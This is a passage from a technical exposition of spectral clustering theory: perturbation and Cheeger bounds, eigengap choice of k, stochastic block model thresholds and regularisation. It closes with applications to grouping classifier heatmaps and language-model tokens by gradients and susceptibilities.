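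For the joined triangles, δ is 1.5 and ε is about 1.12e, so the condition holds up to e ≈ 0.39. The grouping stays correct for much larger e. Sufficient conditions like this one can show that a method can work, but a graph that fails them may still be grouped correctly. They also refer to the true clusters, so checking them on a trained model requires assuming what those clusters are.

### Noise in the edge weights

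So far the disturbance has only added edges. But researchers usually estimate affinities from a sample, such as correlations between neurons over a limited set of texts, and sampling error raises some weights and lowers others. The (k+1)-th eigenvalue can then fall, and the gap in the theorem, which is the distance from the ideal eigenvalues to the disturbed ones, may shrink to zero.

Yu and colleagues give an example with ideal eigenvalues 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and disturbed eigenvalues 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21. The older version of the theorem gives no bound for the middle three eigenvectors, because the disturbed fifth eigenvalue, 21, lies inside the ideal range from 20 to 40. Their version uses only the ideal gap, but its bound has an extra factor of 2. They tested both versions on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 samples of 200 variables, and measured how far a space of ten eigenvectors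 rotated. The older version gave no bound for 25 of the data sets. The median rotation, measured as the square root of the summed squared sines, was 1.80, while the median bounds were 7.30 for the new version and 376 for the old one. The new bound is clearly better, but with ten sines this measure can't exceed √10 ≈ 3.16, so a typical value of either bound in this test didn't rule out any possible rotation.

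The theorem asks for a great deal because it has to cover the worst possible disturbance. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that guaranteeing a sine of 0.01 takes a gap about 157 times the size of the disturbance. (They use the most general version, which has an extra factor of π/2 because the chosen eigenvalues may lie between the others.) Their own bound also takes account of how the disturbance E lines up with the leading eigenvectors. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

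‖E‖/λ + x/δ,

where λ is the smallest of the leading eigenvalues and x is the largest value of |uᵢ′Euⱼ| over pairs of leading eigenvectors. It applies when the gap is at least 4‖E‖ and at most a quarter of λ.

The gain is large for random noise. If the entries of E are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then ‖E‖ is about 2√n, while uᵢ′Euⱼ grows no faster than log n. With 10,000 nodes, ‖E‖ is about 200 and uᵢ′Euⱼ is at most on the order of 9. Randomly scattered accidental similarities therefore rotate the eigenvectors much less than ‖E‖ suggests. Tran and Vu order eigenvalues from largest to smallest, so for clustering one would apply their result to D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalues correspond to the smallest ones of L_sym.

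Error can also come from deliberately using only some of a very large matrix's entries to save computation. *A Subsampled Davis-Kahan Bound for Large-Scale Eigenspace Estimation* (Qing, 2026) extends the Davis-Kahan theorem to matrices in which each entry is kept with a fixed probability, and gives an error bound that depends explicitly on that probability.

### The same weight between every cross pair

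If we replace the single edge between the triangles with nine edges of weight c, one for every cross pair, every node has an edge to every other node. The group contrast (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) is still an exact eigenvector. Each node's entry differs by 2 from the entries of the three nodes in the other triangle and equals those in its own, so the Laplacian multiplies it by 6c. The four remaining eigenvectors sum to zero within each triangle and have eigenvalue 3 + 3c. The contrast therefore comes second as long as 6c < 3 + 3c, which means c < 1.

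At c = 0.9, each node's edges to the other triangle have a total weight of 2.7, while those within its own triangle total only 2. This violates the third assumption of Ng and colleagues, but the eigenvector still hasn't moved. The Davis–Kahan bound for this graph is 2c, so it rules out no rotation when c is 0.5 or more, although the true rotation is zero.

It helps to compare graphs with the same total weight between the triangles:

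| Total cross weight | How it is placed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Spread over all nine pairs | Sine 0, groups exact |
| 0.9 | One edge | Sine 0.22, groups exact |
| 3.6 | Spread over all nine pairs | Sine 0, groups exact |
| 3.6 | One corner to all three nodes of the other triangle | That corner changes groups |

In the last row, the corner's edges to the other triangle have a total weight of 3.6, while those to its own triangle total 2, so it makes sense to move it. But at c = 0.9 every node has more weight to the other triangle than to its own, and none moves because all are affected equally.

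The triangles are one case of a more general fact. Adding the same weight b to every pair of nodes in any graph changes the Laplacian by b(nI − J), where J is again the all-ones matrix. This raises every eigenvalue except the first by nb and leaves all the eigenvectors unchanged, so a uniform background can't blur the groups, however dense it makes the graph. Rescaling cosines to (1 + cos)/2 therefore doesn't by itself harm the eigenvectors of L, which are the same as those of a Laplacian built from the raw cosines with the negative ones kept. Uneven weights do harm them, for example when one feature has moderately high cosines to every member of another group.

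### When eigenvectors are constant on groups

The pattern extends to groups of any size. If f assigns each node a number that depends only on its group, then entry i of Lf is the sum, over the other groups, of node i's total weight to that group times the difference between the two groups' numbers. When all members of a group have the same total weight to every other group, this sum also depends only on the group, so L has k eigenvectors that are constant on the groups. The individual weights can vary freely as long as these totals agree.

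Meila and Shi (2001), in *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation*, proved the corresponding result for the normalised Laplacian. They considered a random walk that steps from node i to node j with probability wᵢⱼ/dᵢ, in proportion to the edge's weight. The matrix of these probabilities, D⁻¹W, has the same eigenvectors as L_rw. It has k eigenvectors that are constant on the groups, with nonzero eigenvalues, exactly when all members of a group have the same total probability of stepping into each group and the k-by-k matrix of these totals is invertible. The probability of moving to each group then depends only on the walk's current group.

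A very active node affects the two conditions differently. Suppose one feature fires so often that all its edges are about twice as heavy as its neighbours'. Its total weight to each of the other groups is then about twice theirs, which breaks the condition for L. Its probabilities of stepping into each group hardly change, so the condition for L_rw still nearly holds. This situation is likely when researchers group features by co-firing, since some features fire far more often than others.

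Spectral clustering uses only the first k eigenvectors, so an eigenvector that is constant on groups helps only if it is among them. In the triangle graph with c above 1, the contrast is still an exact eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is the largest of the six, so spectral clustering does not use it.

### Choosing k by the eigengap

Perturbation theory also supports using the eigengap to choose the number of groups, k. Weak links raise the zero eigenvalues of separate components only slightly, so the rule is to choose the k for which the first k eigenvalues are very small and the next is relatively large. For the triangles joined by an edge of weight 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14, so the rule correctly gives two groups. Asking for three groups would be a mistake because the third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues are equal. The third eigenvector is therefore an arbitrary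 choice from a three-dimensional space, and a different solver could return different groups.

Von Luxburg tested the rule by increasing the overlap between her four bell curves, using nearest-neighbour graphs. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was clear at first, then harder to see, and in the last sample all the gaps were about equal. The number of groups in that sample was also hard to tell from the histogram. The rule works when the groups are obvious, which limits its value for neurons and features, where researchers most need help choosing k.

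The rule can also miss groups that the eigenvectors represent perfectly. With uniform cross weights of c = 0.5, the triangle graph has eigenvalues 0, 3 and four copies of 4.5. The largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so the rule gives a single group, even though the second eigenvector separates the triangles without error. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue only when c is below 1/3. A dense graph with a high, even background can therefore contain recoverable groups without having the small eigenvalues that the rule relies on.

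### Distance to ambiguity

If the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues coincide, the first k eigenvectors are no longer well defined, and tiny changes to the weights can produce different groups. Andreotti, Edelmann and colleagues proposed measuring how far a graph is from that point in *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2021). They first proved that the eigengap divided by √2 equals the size of the smallest change to L that makes the two eigenvalues coincide, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

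This smallest change can alter any entry, and the resulting matrix is usually not the Laplacian of any graph. Andreotti and colleagues therefore defined a structured distance to ambiguity, which allows only changes to the weights of existing edges and keeps them non-negative. It is never smaller than the scaled eigengap and is often much larger. For the joined triangles with e = 0.1 and k = 1, the scaled eigengap is 0.064/√2 ≈ 0.045. The two lowest eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian coincide only if the graph is disconnected, and the smallest change that disconnects this one is deleting the link, which changes L by 0.2.

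Finding the structured distance generally takes a two-level search. The inner search fixes the size of the change and adjusts the weights step by step to make the gap as small as possible. The outer search looks for the smallest size at which the gap closes. If the inner search stops at a local optimum, which can happen, the computed distance is too large.

One can then choose the k with the greatest distance. Andreotti and colleagues tested this on 250 samples of 120 numbers, drawn around six evenly spaced centres, and let k range from 4 to 8. With one setting of the Gaussian similarity, the structured distance chose six groups in 78.0% of samples and the plain eigengap in 69.6%. With a wider setting, the figures were 95.6% and 89.6%, so changing the similarity function made more difference than changing the stability measure. On random graphs with planted communities, the two measures rarely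 differed by more than one group. Because the structured distance takes far more computation, Andreotti and colleagues don't recommend it as an everyday replacement for the eigengap, but see it as a check on the eigengap in special cases.

Both measures start from a finished graph, so a large distance means the groups would survive small changes to the edge weights. A different affinity could still give other groups that are just as stable.

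Guglielmi and Sicilia made the search more efficient by measuring the change in the weights W rather than in L. The search then only has to track a rank-4 matrix, which can be stored as a few columns of n numbers. This helps when W has more than 4n nonzero entries, as it does in any graph that links each feature to its ten nearest neighbours. Their faster method doesn't enforce non-negative weights, but they report that negative weights were uncommon in their experiments, and they switch to the slower search when one occurs.

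## Guarantees and failures for graphs that stay connected

Unlike the perturbation bounds, which start from a set of intended groups, a second approach starts from the graph alone. The best division is defined as the one that cuts the least edge weight relative to the size of the pieces, and the analysis measures how close the division obtained from the eigenvectors comes to it.

### Conductance and the normalised cut

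Minimising the severed weight on its own works badly. As von Luxburg notes, the best such cut often just splits one node from the rest, so a useful criterion has to take size into account. The volume of a set S is the sum of its members' degrees, and its conductance is

Φ(S) = (weight of the edges leaving S) / vol(S).

The conductance Φ(S) is the share of the edge weight of a set S that leads outside it. It is also the probability that a random walk leaves S on its first step, if it starts at a node of S chosen in proportion to degree. The normalised cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000, is the sum of the two groups' conductances: Ncut(A, B) = Φ(A) + Φ(B). An older criterion, RatioCut, divides the weight of the cut edges by each group's number of nodes instead of its volume.

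In the two triangles joined by an edge of weight 0.1, each triangle has a volume of 6.1 and a conductance of 0.1/6.1 ≈ 0.016, so separating them gives a normalised cut of 0.033. Cutting off a single corner that is not on the joining edge removes edges of total weight 2 and gives a normalised cut of about 1.2.

Finding the division with the smallest normalised cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead:

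1. Encode a division into A and B as a list f, with fᵢ = √(vol(B)/vol(A)) on A and −√(vol(A)/vol(B)) on B.
2. For every such list, f′Lf / f′Df equals Ncut(A, B), and the degree-weighted sum Σdᵢfᵢ is zero.
3. Drop the requirement that f has only two values. Among all non-zero lists with a degree-weighted sum of zero, the second eigenvector of L_rw makes the ratio smallest, and the minimum is the second eigenvalue.
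4. Turn this eigenvector back into two groups, by sign or with k-means.

The second eigenvalue can therefore never exceed the best normalised cut. For the triangles, the eigenvalue is 0.0314 and the best cut is 0.0328. The same steps applied to RatioCut give the unnormalised L, so choosing a Laplacian means choosing how to measure a group's size.

The fourth step can produce a much worse cut than the best one. Von Luxburg describes "cockroach graphs", which Guattery and Miller studied in 1998. Each graph has two parallel chains of 2m nodes each, joined by rungs along one half only. The best balanced cut goes across both chains and severs two edges. The second eigenvector of L separates one chain from the other, which severs all m rungs. With 200 nodes, that is 50 edges instead of two.

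### The Cheeger inequality

Let h be the smallest conductance of any set with at most half the total volume. The Cheeger inequality relates it to the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian:

λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂).

The left side follows from the relaxation, because the best normalised cut is at most 2h. The proof of the right side gives an algorithm that sorts the nodes by their entries in the second eigenvector (of L_rw), tries every place to cut the sorted list in two, and keeps the cut with the lowest conductance. This sweep always finds a cut with conductance at most √(2λ₂), and so at most 2√h. If the best possible conductance is 0.0001, the sweep finds a cut with conductance 0.02 or less. That could still be 200 times the best, so the guarantee allows failures like those on the cockroach graphs. K-means on the same eigenvector does not have this guarantee.

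For the joined triangles, the inequality places h between 0.0157 and 0.25, and the true value, 0.0164, is near the lower end. *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (2013) explains this by proving that, for any l, the sweep's conductance is at most a constant times l·λ₂/√λₗ. When the third eigenvalue is large, as it is here, the conductance is therefore roughly proportional to λ₂. The square root in Cheeger's upper bound matters only when many eigenvalues are small.

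The version for k groups came much later. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, considered k non-overlapping sets and the largest conductance among them. Writing ρ(k) for the smallest value this can take, they proved that

λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C·k²·√λₖ,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the graph. If k eigenvalues are close enough to zero, the graph therefore contains k sets that are all weakly attached to the rest. The sets may leave some nodes over, and if they have to cover the whole graph, k² becomes k³.

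The factor of k² makes the upper bound weak when there are many groups. Conductance never exceeds 1, so with k = 100 and C = 1 the bound is informative only if λ₁₀₀ is below 10⁻⁸. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) also notes that the bound can be trivial for large k. Lee and colleagues obtained a much better bound, C·√(λ₂ₖ log k), by using a later eigenvalue, and showed that some dependence on k is unavoidable.

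Their proof gives each node a row of eigenvector entries, as spectral clustering does, but then divides the rows with a random geometric partition. They left open whether k-means would also work.

### Well-clustered graphs

Peng, Sun and Zanetti (2014), in *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs*, answered that question for graphs in which the ratio

Υ(k) = λₖ₊₁ / ρ(k)

is large. Here the k sets behind ρ(k) must cover the graph. A small ρ(k) means that a division into k weakly linked groups exists. A large λₖ₊₁ means that no division into k + 1 groups is nearly as good, since at least one of those groups would have a conductance of λₖ₊₁/2 or more. The condition doesn't assume that the edges are random, so it can apply to graphs that no simple random model describes.

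The argument connecting this ratio to the eigenvectors is short. Macgregor and Sun (2022), in *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond*, give it in a form that holds for any value of Υ:

1. Take a group's indicator vector, multiply each entry by the square root of the node's degree, and scale the result to length 1. Call it g.
2. The number g′L_sym g is exactly the group's conductance, so it is at most ρ(k).
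3. Split g into a part in the space of the first k eigenvectors and a remainder r. The remainder adds at least λₖ₊₁·|r|² to g′L_sym g.
4. Therefore |r|² is at most ρ(k)/λₖ₊₁, which is 1/Υ(k).

The Davis–Kahan bound depends on the largest stretch that the links between groups can cause, while this bound depends only on the links' total weight relative to each group's volume. For the joined triangles, λ₃ is 1.45 and Υ(2) is about 89, so |r|² is at most 0.011. Its true value is about 0.0005.

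Getting from eigenvectors to groups takes more work. Peng and colleagues required Υ to be at least of order k³, and showed that the volume of misplaced nodes in each group is then at most of order k³/Υ times the group's volume. They also showed that the conductance of the returned groups is at most 1.1 times that of the best ones plus a term of order k³/Υ. For 200 groups of features, k³ is 8 million. Macgregor and Sun removed the dependence on k for groups whose volumes are between half and twice the average. They showed that if k-means finds its best solution and Υ is at least 4352, the misplaced share of the total volume is at most 4352/Υ.

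These constants are far too large for practical use. With a linking edge of 0.1, the triangles have a ratio of 89 and k-means recovers them exactly, but the theorem doesn't cover them until the edge is weaker than about 0.002. Guaranteeing at most 1% misplaced volume would require Υ to be at least 435,200. Since the normalised Laplacian's eigenvalues are at most 2, every group would then need a conductance below about 1 in 218,000. The result explains why spectral clustering can work without a random model, but it won't certify groups of neurons or features.

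The four-step argument is more useful for checking the groups that k-means returned, because it holds for any set of nodes, with the set's own conductance in place of ρ(k). If every group's conductance is far below λₖ₊₁, the groups are close to the eigenvector space, and so is any other division with equally low conductances. Low conductance alone doesn't guarantee this. Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2013), in *Partitioning into Expanders*, therefore looked for groups that are also hard to cut internally. They proved that a large enough jump from λₖ to λₖ₊₁ guarantees k groups whose internal conductance is much higher than their conductance to the outside.

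Macgregor and Sun also found that fewer than k eigenvectors can work better when the links between groups follow a pattern, with some pairs of groups much more strongly linked than others. When they divided one image into 6 segments, 3 eigenvectors gave a Rand index (the share of pixel pairs on which two divisions agree) of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for 6. For another image with 45 segments, 7 eigenvectors gave 0.92, compared with 0.80 for 45.

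### Random graphs with planted groups

The theorems so far give sufficient conditions for recovering the groups. To find out when no method can recover them, researchers use the stochastic block model, a random graph whose groups are known, so they can count a method's errors. The model assigns each node to a group and links each pair of nodes independently, with one probability if they share a group and another if they don't.

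Take two equal groups with link probabilities a·log n/n within a group and b·log n/n between groups, where a is larger than b and the logarithm is natural. Abbe, Bandeira and Hall (2014), in *Exact Recovery in the Stochastic Block Model*, proved that the groups can be recovered without any error, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, if

√a − √b > √2,

and that no algorithm can do so if √a − √b is smaller than √2.

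The threshold comes from individual nodes that, by chance, have more links to the other group than to their own. Even someone who knew every other node's group would misplace such a node. Each node has a probability of at most about n^(−(√a−√b)²/2) of being one, so their expected number is at most about n times that. This bound shrinks to zero exactly when √a − √b exceeds √2.

With b = 2, the threshold is at a = 8. In a graph of 10,000 nodes, a node at this threshold has on average 37 links to its own group and 9 to the other. Exact recovery takes more links than connectivity does. Abbe (2017), in *Community detection and stochastic block models*, rewrites the recovery condition as (a + b)/2 > 1 + √(ab), whereas the graph is connected once (a + b)/2 > 1. For k equal groups, √k replaces √2 in the original condition.

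Spectral clustering reaches this limit. *Strong Consistency, Graph Laplacians, and the Stochastic Block Model* (Deng, Ling and Strohmer, 2020) proves that the signs of the second eigenvector recover both groups exactly whenever √a − √b > √2, for both the normalised and unnormalised Laplacians. The Davis–Kahan bound is too weak to show this for L, because the disturbance and the eigengap both grow like log n. *Strong Consistency of Spectral Clustering for Stochastic Block Models* (Su, Wang and Zhang, 2017) proves exact recovery for k-means with more than two groups, under conditions on the degrees and the number of groups.

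Just below the threshold, the best methods recover approximate groups with few errors. With a = 6, b = 2 and 10,000 nodes, the formula gives an average of about 72 unlucky nodes, or less than 1%. As long as a is larger than b, the share of nodes that the best methods misplace tends to zero as the graph grows.

Much sparser graphs have a second, lower threshold. If the link probabilities are a/n and b/n, the average degree stays constant as the graph grows, and some nodes have no links at all. Exact recovery is then impossible. An algorithm can still do better than chance if (a − b)² > 2(a + b), and below that no algorithm can. With a = 4 and b = 1, for example, the left side is 9 and the right side is 10. Spectral clustering would still return two groups, but no algorithm can find the true groups better than chance, even though four fifths of all links fall within them. Abbe adds that, for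 two equal groups, one can't even reliably tell such a graph from a random graph with no groups.

Abbe suggests using the thresholds to judge real data. A block model fitted to 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, joined when one linked to the other, gave a detection score of 7.8 and an exact-recovery score of 1.8. Under the model, each task is possible when its score exceeds 1. The best algorithms matched the known political leaning of about 95% of the blogs, not all of them, so the model is evidently only an approximation even for data that Abbe calls particularly well behaved.

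### Weakly attached sets and uneven degrees

The block model gives every node in a group the same expected degree. Real graphs often have a sparse periphery, and conductance works poorly there. *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (Zhang and Rohe, 2018) studies "dangling sets", groups of g nodes that form a tree and connect to the rest of the graph by one edge. With unit weights, such a set has volume 2g − 1, so its conductance is 1/(2g − 1).

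Suppose links within two equal groups are 20 times as likely as links between them. Each group then has a conductance of about 1/21. A dangling set of 12 nodes has a conductance of 1/23, so clustering with the normalised Laplacian can cut off those 12 nodes instead of separating the two groups. Zhang and Rohe proved that, in random graphs with a sparse periphery, the expected number of dangling sets of g nodes grows in proportion to the size of the graph, for any fixed g. Every two of these sets add an eigenvalue below 1/(g − 1). A large graph can therefore have thousands of small eigenvalues that reflect only noise, and the eigenvectors for the real groups may come far down the list.

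Whether this happens depends on the similarity graph. Every dangling set contains a node with only one edge, so an either-way nearest-neighbour graph with two or more neighbours per node has no dangling sets. Threshold graphs, mutual-neighbour graphs and graphs of rare co-firing can have many.

A common remedy, regularised spectral clustering, adds a small weight τ/n to every pair of nodes. Like any uniform background, this leaves the eigenvectors of L unchanged, but it changes those of the normalised Laplacians because every degree rises by τ. If the average degree and τ are both 20 in the example above, the conductance of the dangling set rises from 0.04 to 0.92. The conductance of each real group rises only from 0.05 to 0.27, so the real division is now clearly better.

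Zhang and Rohe tested this on 37 real networks. They hid half the edges, used the other half to divide each network in two, and measured conductance on the hidden edges. Plain spectral clustering tended to cut off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer, while the regularised version typically found sets of thousands of nodes. Some of the small sets had no internal edges among the hidden ones, so they were products of chance. In principle, τ should be large compared with degrees in the periphery and small compared with degrees in the core. Zhang and Rohe found these limits hard to apply and set τ to the average degree.

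Individual nodes can cause similar trouble, and how they do so depends on the matrix. In the weight table W, a hub with m neighbours produces an eigenvalue of about √m, with an eigenvector concentrated around the hub. In a sparse block model with a = 5 and b = 1, the eigenvalue for the groups is about 2, so a hub with nine neighbours produces a larger one, about 3. Abbe reports that such outliers also affect the standard Laplacians, and that regularisation doesn't fully solve the problem in the sparsest graphs. A matrix based on walks that never turn straight back along an edge works down to the detection threshold.

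L can fail because of nodes with few links. A vector concentrated on one node has f′Lf / Σfᵢ² equal to about that node's degree. In a block model with 600 nodes, a = 6 and b = 2, the eigenvalue for the groups is about 12.8 and the average degree is 25.6. By chance, about one node has 12 links or fewer, which is enough to push the group eigenvector out of second place. This fits the simulations of Deng and colleagues, also with 600 nodes. Below the exact-recovery threshold, the normalised Laplacian placed far more nodes correctly than L did, though they could often find an eigenvector of L other than the second that matched the groups well.

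Normalising the Laplacian can also make recovery worse. *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models* (2024) proves that in some block models with uneven link probabilities, the unnormalised Laplacian recovers both groups exactly while the normalised versions misplace at least 24% of the nodes. In these models, some pairs within a group are up to six times as likely to be linked as others, and links between groups are half as likely as the least likely links within a group.

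An invented case with the same ratios shows how this can happen. Let the first group consist of two halves, with link probability 6p inside each half and p between them. The second group has link probability p throughout, and pairs from different groups have p/2. If we use these probabilities as edge weights, the normalised Laplacian has an eigenvalue of 0.375 for the contrast between the two halves and 0.458 for the contrast between the groups, so its second eigenvector splits the first group. For L, the corresponding eigenvalues are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the second eigenvector separates the true groups. Each dense half has a large volume, so it counts as a substantial group when size is measured by volume.

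The right Laplacian therefore depends on why the degrees vary. Normalising helps when some nodes have heavier or lighter edges throughout, as with features that fire at very different rates, but it can hurt when one group contains much denser parts.

### A ring with no groups

A graph can have small eigenvalues without having groups. Take 100 nodes in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours with weight 1. The eigenvalues of L are 2 − 2cos(2πj/100), and all except the first and last come in equal pairs. The second and third are 0.0039, the fourth and fifth are 0.0158, and the sixth and seventh are 0.035. All six are near zero, though every node is in the same position as every other.

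The small second eigenvalue does reflect a cheap cut. Severing two edges separates the ring into halves, each with a conductance of 2/100. But there are 50 equally good ways to do this, and each half is as easy to cut as the whole:

| | Triangles joined by weight 0.1 | Ring of 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance of each half | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Lowest conductance of a cut inside a half | 1 | 0.020 |
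| Υ(2) | 89 | 0.1 |

The conductances of the halves are almost the same in both graphs, but the other two rows differ. For the ring, Υ(k) is at most 2 for every k, so the theorems on well-clustered graphs rightly don't apply.

Spectral clustering still divides the ring into groups. The second and third eigenvectors are waves that go once around the ring, and any rotation of the pair is equally valid. With two groups, the cut falls where the wave crosses zero, which depends on the rotation the solver returns. The jump in eigenvalues from 0.0039 to 0.0158 might suggest three groups instead. In that case, the nodes' rows are evenly spaced on a circle, and k-means divides them into three arcs whose position depends on its starting centres. Rings also occur among the features of language models, so this can happen in practice.

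Rerunning the calculation with different random starts would expose the problem here, because the boundaries would move. But this check fails if one edge is even slightly weaker than the others, say by 1%. The two equal eigenvalues then separate, and the second eigenvector always changes sign at that edge and at the point directly opposite. Every run returns the same two halves, even though the ring is no weaker at the opposite point than anywhere else.

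## Grouping inputs by activations, heatmaps and gradients

Spectral clustering can group a model's inputs as well as its parts. Each node is then an image, or a token in its context, described by a vector taken from the model. If the vector reflects how the model processed the input, inputs in the same group should be ones the model processes similarly, even if they look different to a person.

### Heatmaps of image classifiers

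*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to look for classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

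Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's score for a class and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Every pixel ends up with a number, and the numbers add up to the score. The researchers then shrank the heatmaps to a common size and clustered them, one class at a time.

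Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the graph in the appendix to their preprint. They linked two heatmaps if either was among the other's k nearest neighbours, gave every edge a weight of 1, and used the unnormalised Laplacian. They set k to log n, which is about six neighbours for 300 images. Weighting edges by distance instead gave very similar results. They note that real data seldom fall into cleanly separate groups, so they looked for eigenvalues close to zero followed by an eigengap, rather than exact zeros.

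For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps formed four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag from one horse photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made it detect a horse. The neural network did not use the tag.

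The source tag produced two groups because some photographs were upright and others were wide. Both groups probably reflect a single shortcut. The affinity compares heatmaps position by position, and resizing heatmaps of different shapes puts the tag in different places, so the affinity separates them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse images tested the method on a known answer. The heatmaps for aeroplanes also had large eigengaps, and one of the groups consisted of images in which the neural network relied on the padding at the borders. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually meant plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the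 network's output.

Approximate groups work well here because the clustering only had to put enough similar heatmaps together for a person to notice the pattern. A few misplaced images would have done little harm. The evidence that the classifiers used the tag and the padding came from editing the images, not from the eigengap. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a later review, lists shortcuts in many fields, including medical imaging models that respond to hospital identifiers and scanner properties.

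### Gradients of single tokens

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills, which they called quanta, and used spectral clustering to look for them. They represented each token by the gradient of the model's loss on it, which lists how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. Two tokens' gradients should overlap if the model uses the same internal parts to predict them, and be nearly perpendicular if it uses different parts.

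Because the method takes a lot of computation, they applied it to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, partly because the method did not group these together well in early experiments. They measured affinity by angular similarity, 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between two gradients.

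Michaud and colleagues showed examples from a run with 400 clusters. In one cluster, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the predicted numbers differed between examples. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but usually for a shared reason. For a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "One day", and another contained nouns the story had already mentioned. They report that many, but not all, clusters were coherent.

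Michaud and colleagues chose the number 400 rather than deriving it from the data. They say that it is unclear in advance how many clusters to use, and they repeated the analysis with many different numbers. An eigengap would be hard to see in any case, because two unrelated tokens, whose gradients are perpendicular, still get an affinity of 0.5, so the graph joins nearly every pair of tokens.

A simplified example with 400 groups of 25 tokens, and an affinity of 1 within groups and 0.5 between them, shows how strong this background is. Each token has a total edge weight of 24 to its own group and about 4,988 to the others, so 99.5% of its edge weight leads outside its group. The normalised Laplacian has one eigenvalue of 0, 399 of 0.9977 and 9,600 of 1.0002. Because the background is uniform, the first 400 eigenvectors still identify the groups perfectly, but the eigengap rule would give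 one group, as it did for the evenly linked triangles.

Noise is the greater danger, and it is likely to hide small groups first. In this example, a group of m tokens produces an eigenvalue of W about m/2 above those of the patternless directions. Random errors with standard deviation s in the affinities of 10,000 tokens create a disturbance of size 200s. At s = 0.05 the disturbance is 10, which is less than the 12.5 for a group of 25 tokens but more than the 2.5 for a group of five.

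Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts that most groups are small, with the size of the r-th largest group falling roughly as r to the power −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. They also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 known subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent −1.4. The cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1, so the clustering distorted the sizes of the skills even though they were separate by construction. Because this comparison uses only group sizes, it does not show how many samples were misplaced.

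The clustering also assigns each token a single skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than in one sudden drop. If skills are separate units, this suggests that most tokens depend on several of them.

### Susceptibility clusters

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped far more tokens, using a shorter vector for each. They sampled slightly altered versions of the weights of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. For each of 32 components, such as an attention head, they measured how the loss on one token varies together with the overall loss when that component's weights change. The 32 results form the token's susceptibility vector, which they computed for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including legal documents,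 code and mathematics problems.

They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, by the either-way rule and with weights that adapt to the local density of points. They did not use Laplacian eigenvectors to find the groups. Their method is a local search for sets with low conductance:

1. Pick a random starting token that the search has not yet dealt with.
2. Run a random walk that jumps back to the starting token with probability 0.001 at each step, and rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them. This ranking is called personalised PageRank.
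3. Try every place to cut the ranked list, and keep the cut whose top part has the lowest conductance.
4. If this set contains over 99% of the ranked tokens, treat it as part of a dense central mass and discard all the ranked tokens. If it has fewer than 20, discard only the starting token. Otherwise, record it as a cluster.
5. Remove the tokens just dealt with from the list of possible starting points, and repeat until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

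The third step resembles the sweep in the proof of the Cheeger inequality, with PageRank scores in place of an eigenvector. The search doesn't need a value for k and can leave tokens ungrouped. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, which cover at most 64% of the data. The number of clusters still depends on settings such as the number of neighbours and the minimum cluster size, though Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the settings made little difference.

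Many of the clusters reflect a token's function as well as its identity. Asterisks for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks for text formatting, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" were in the same cluster. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their tokens.

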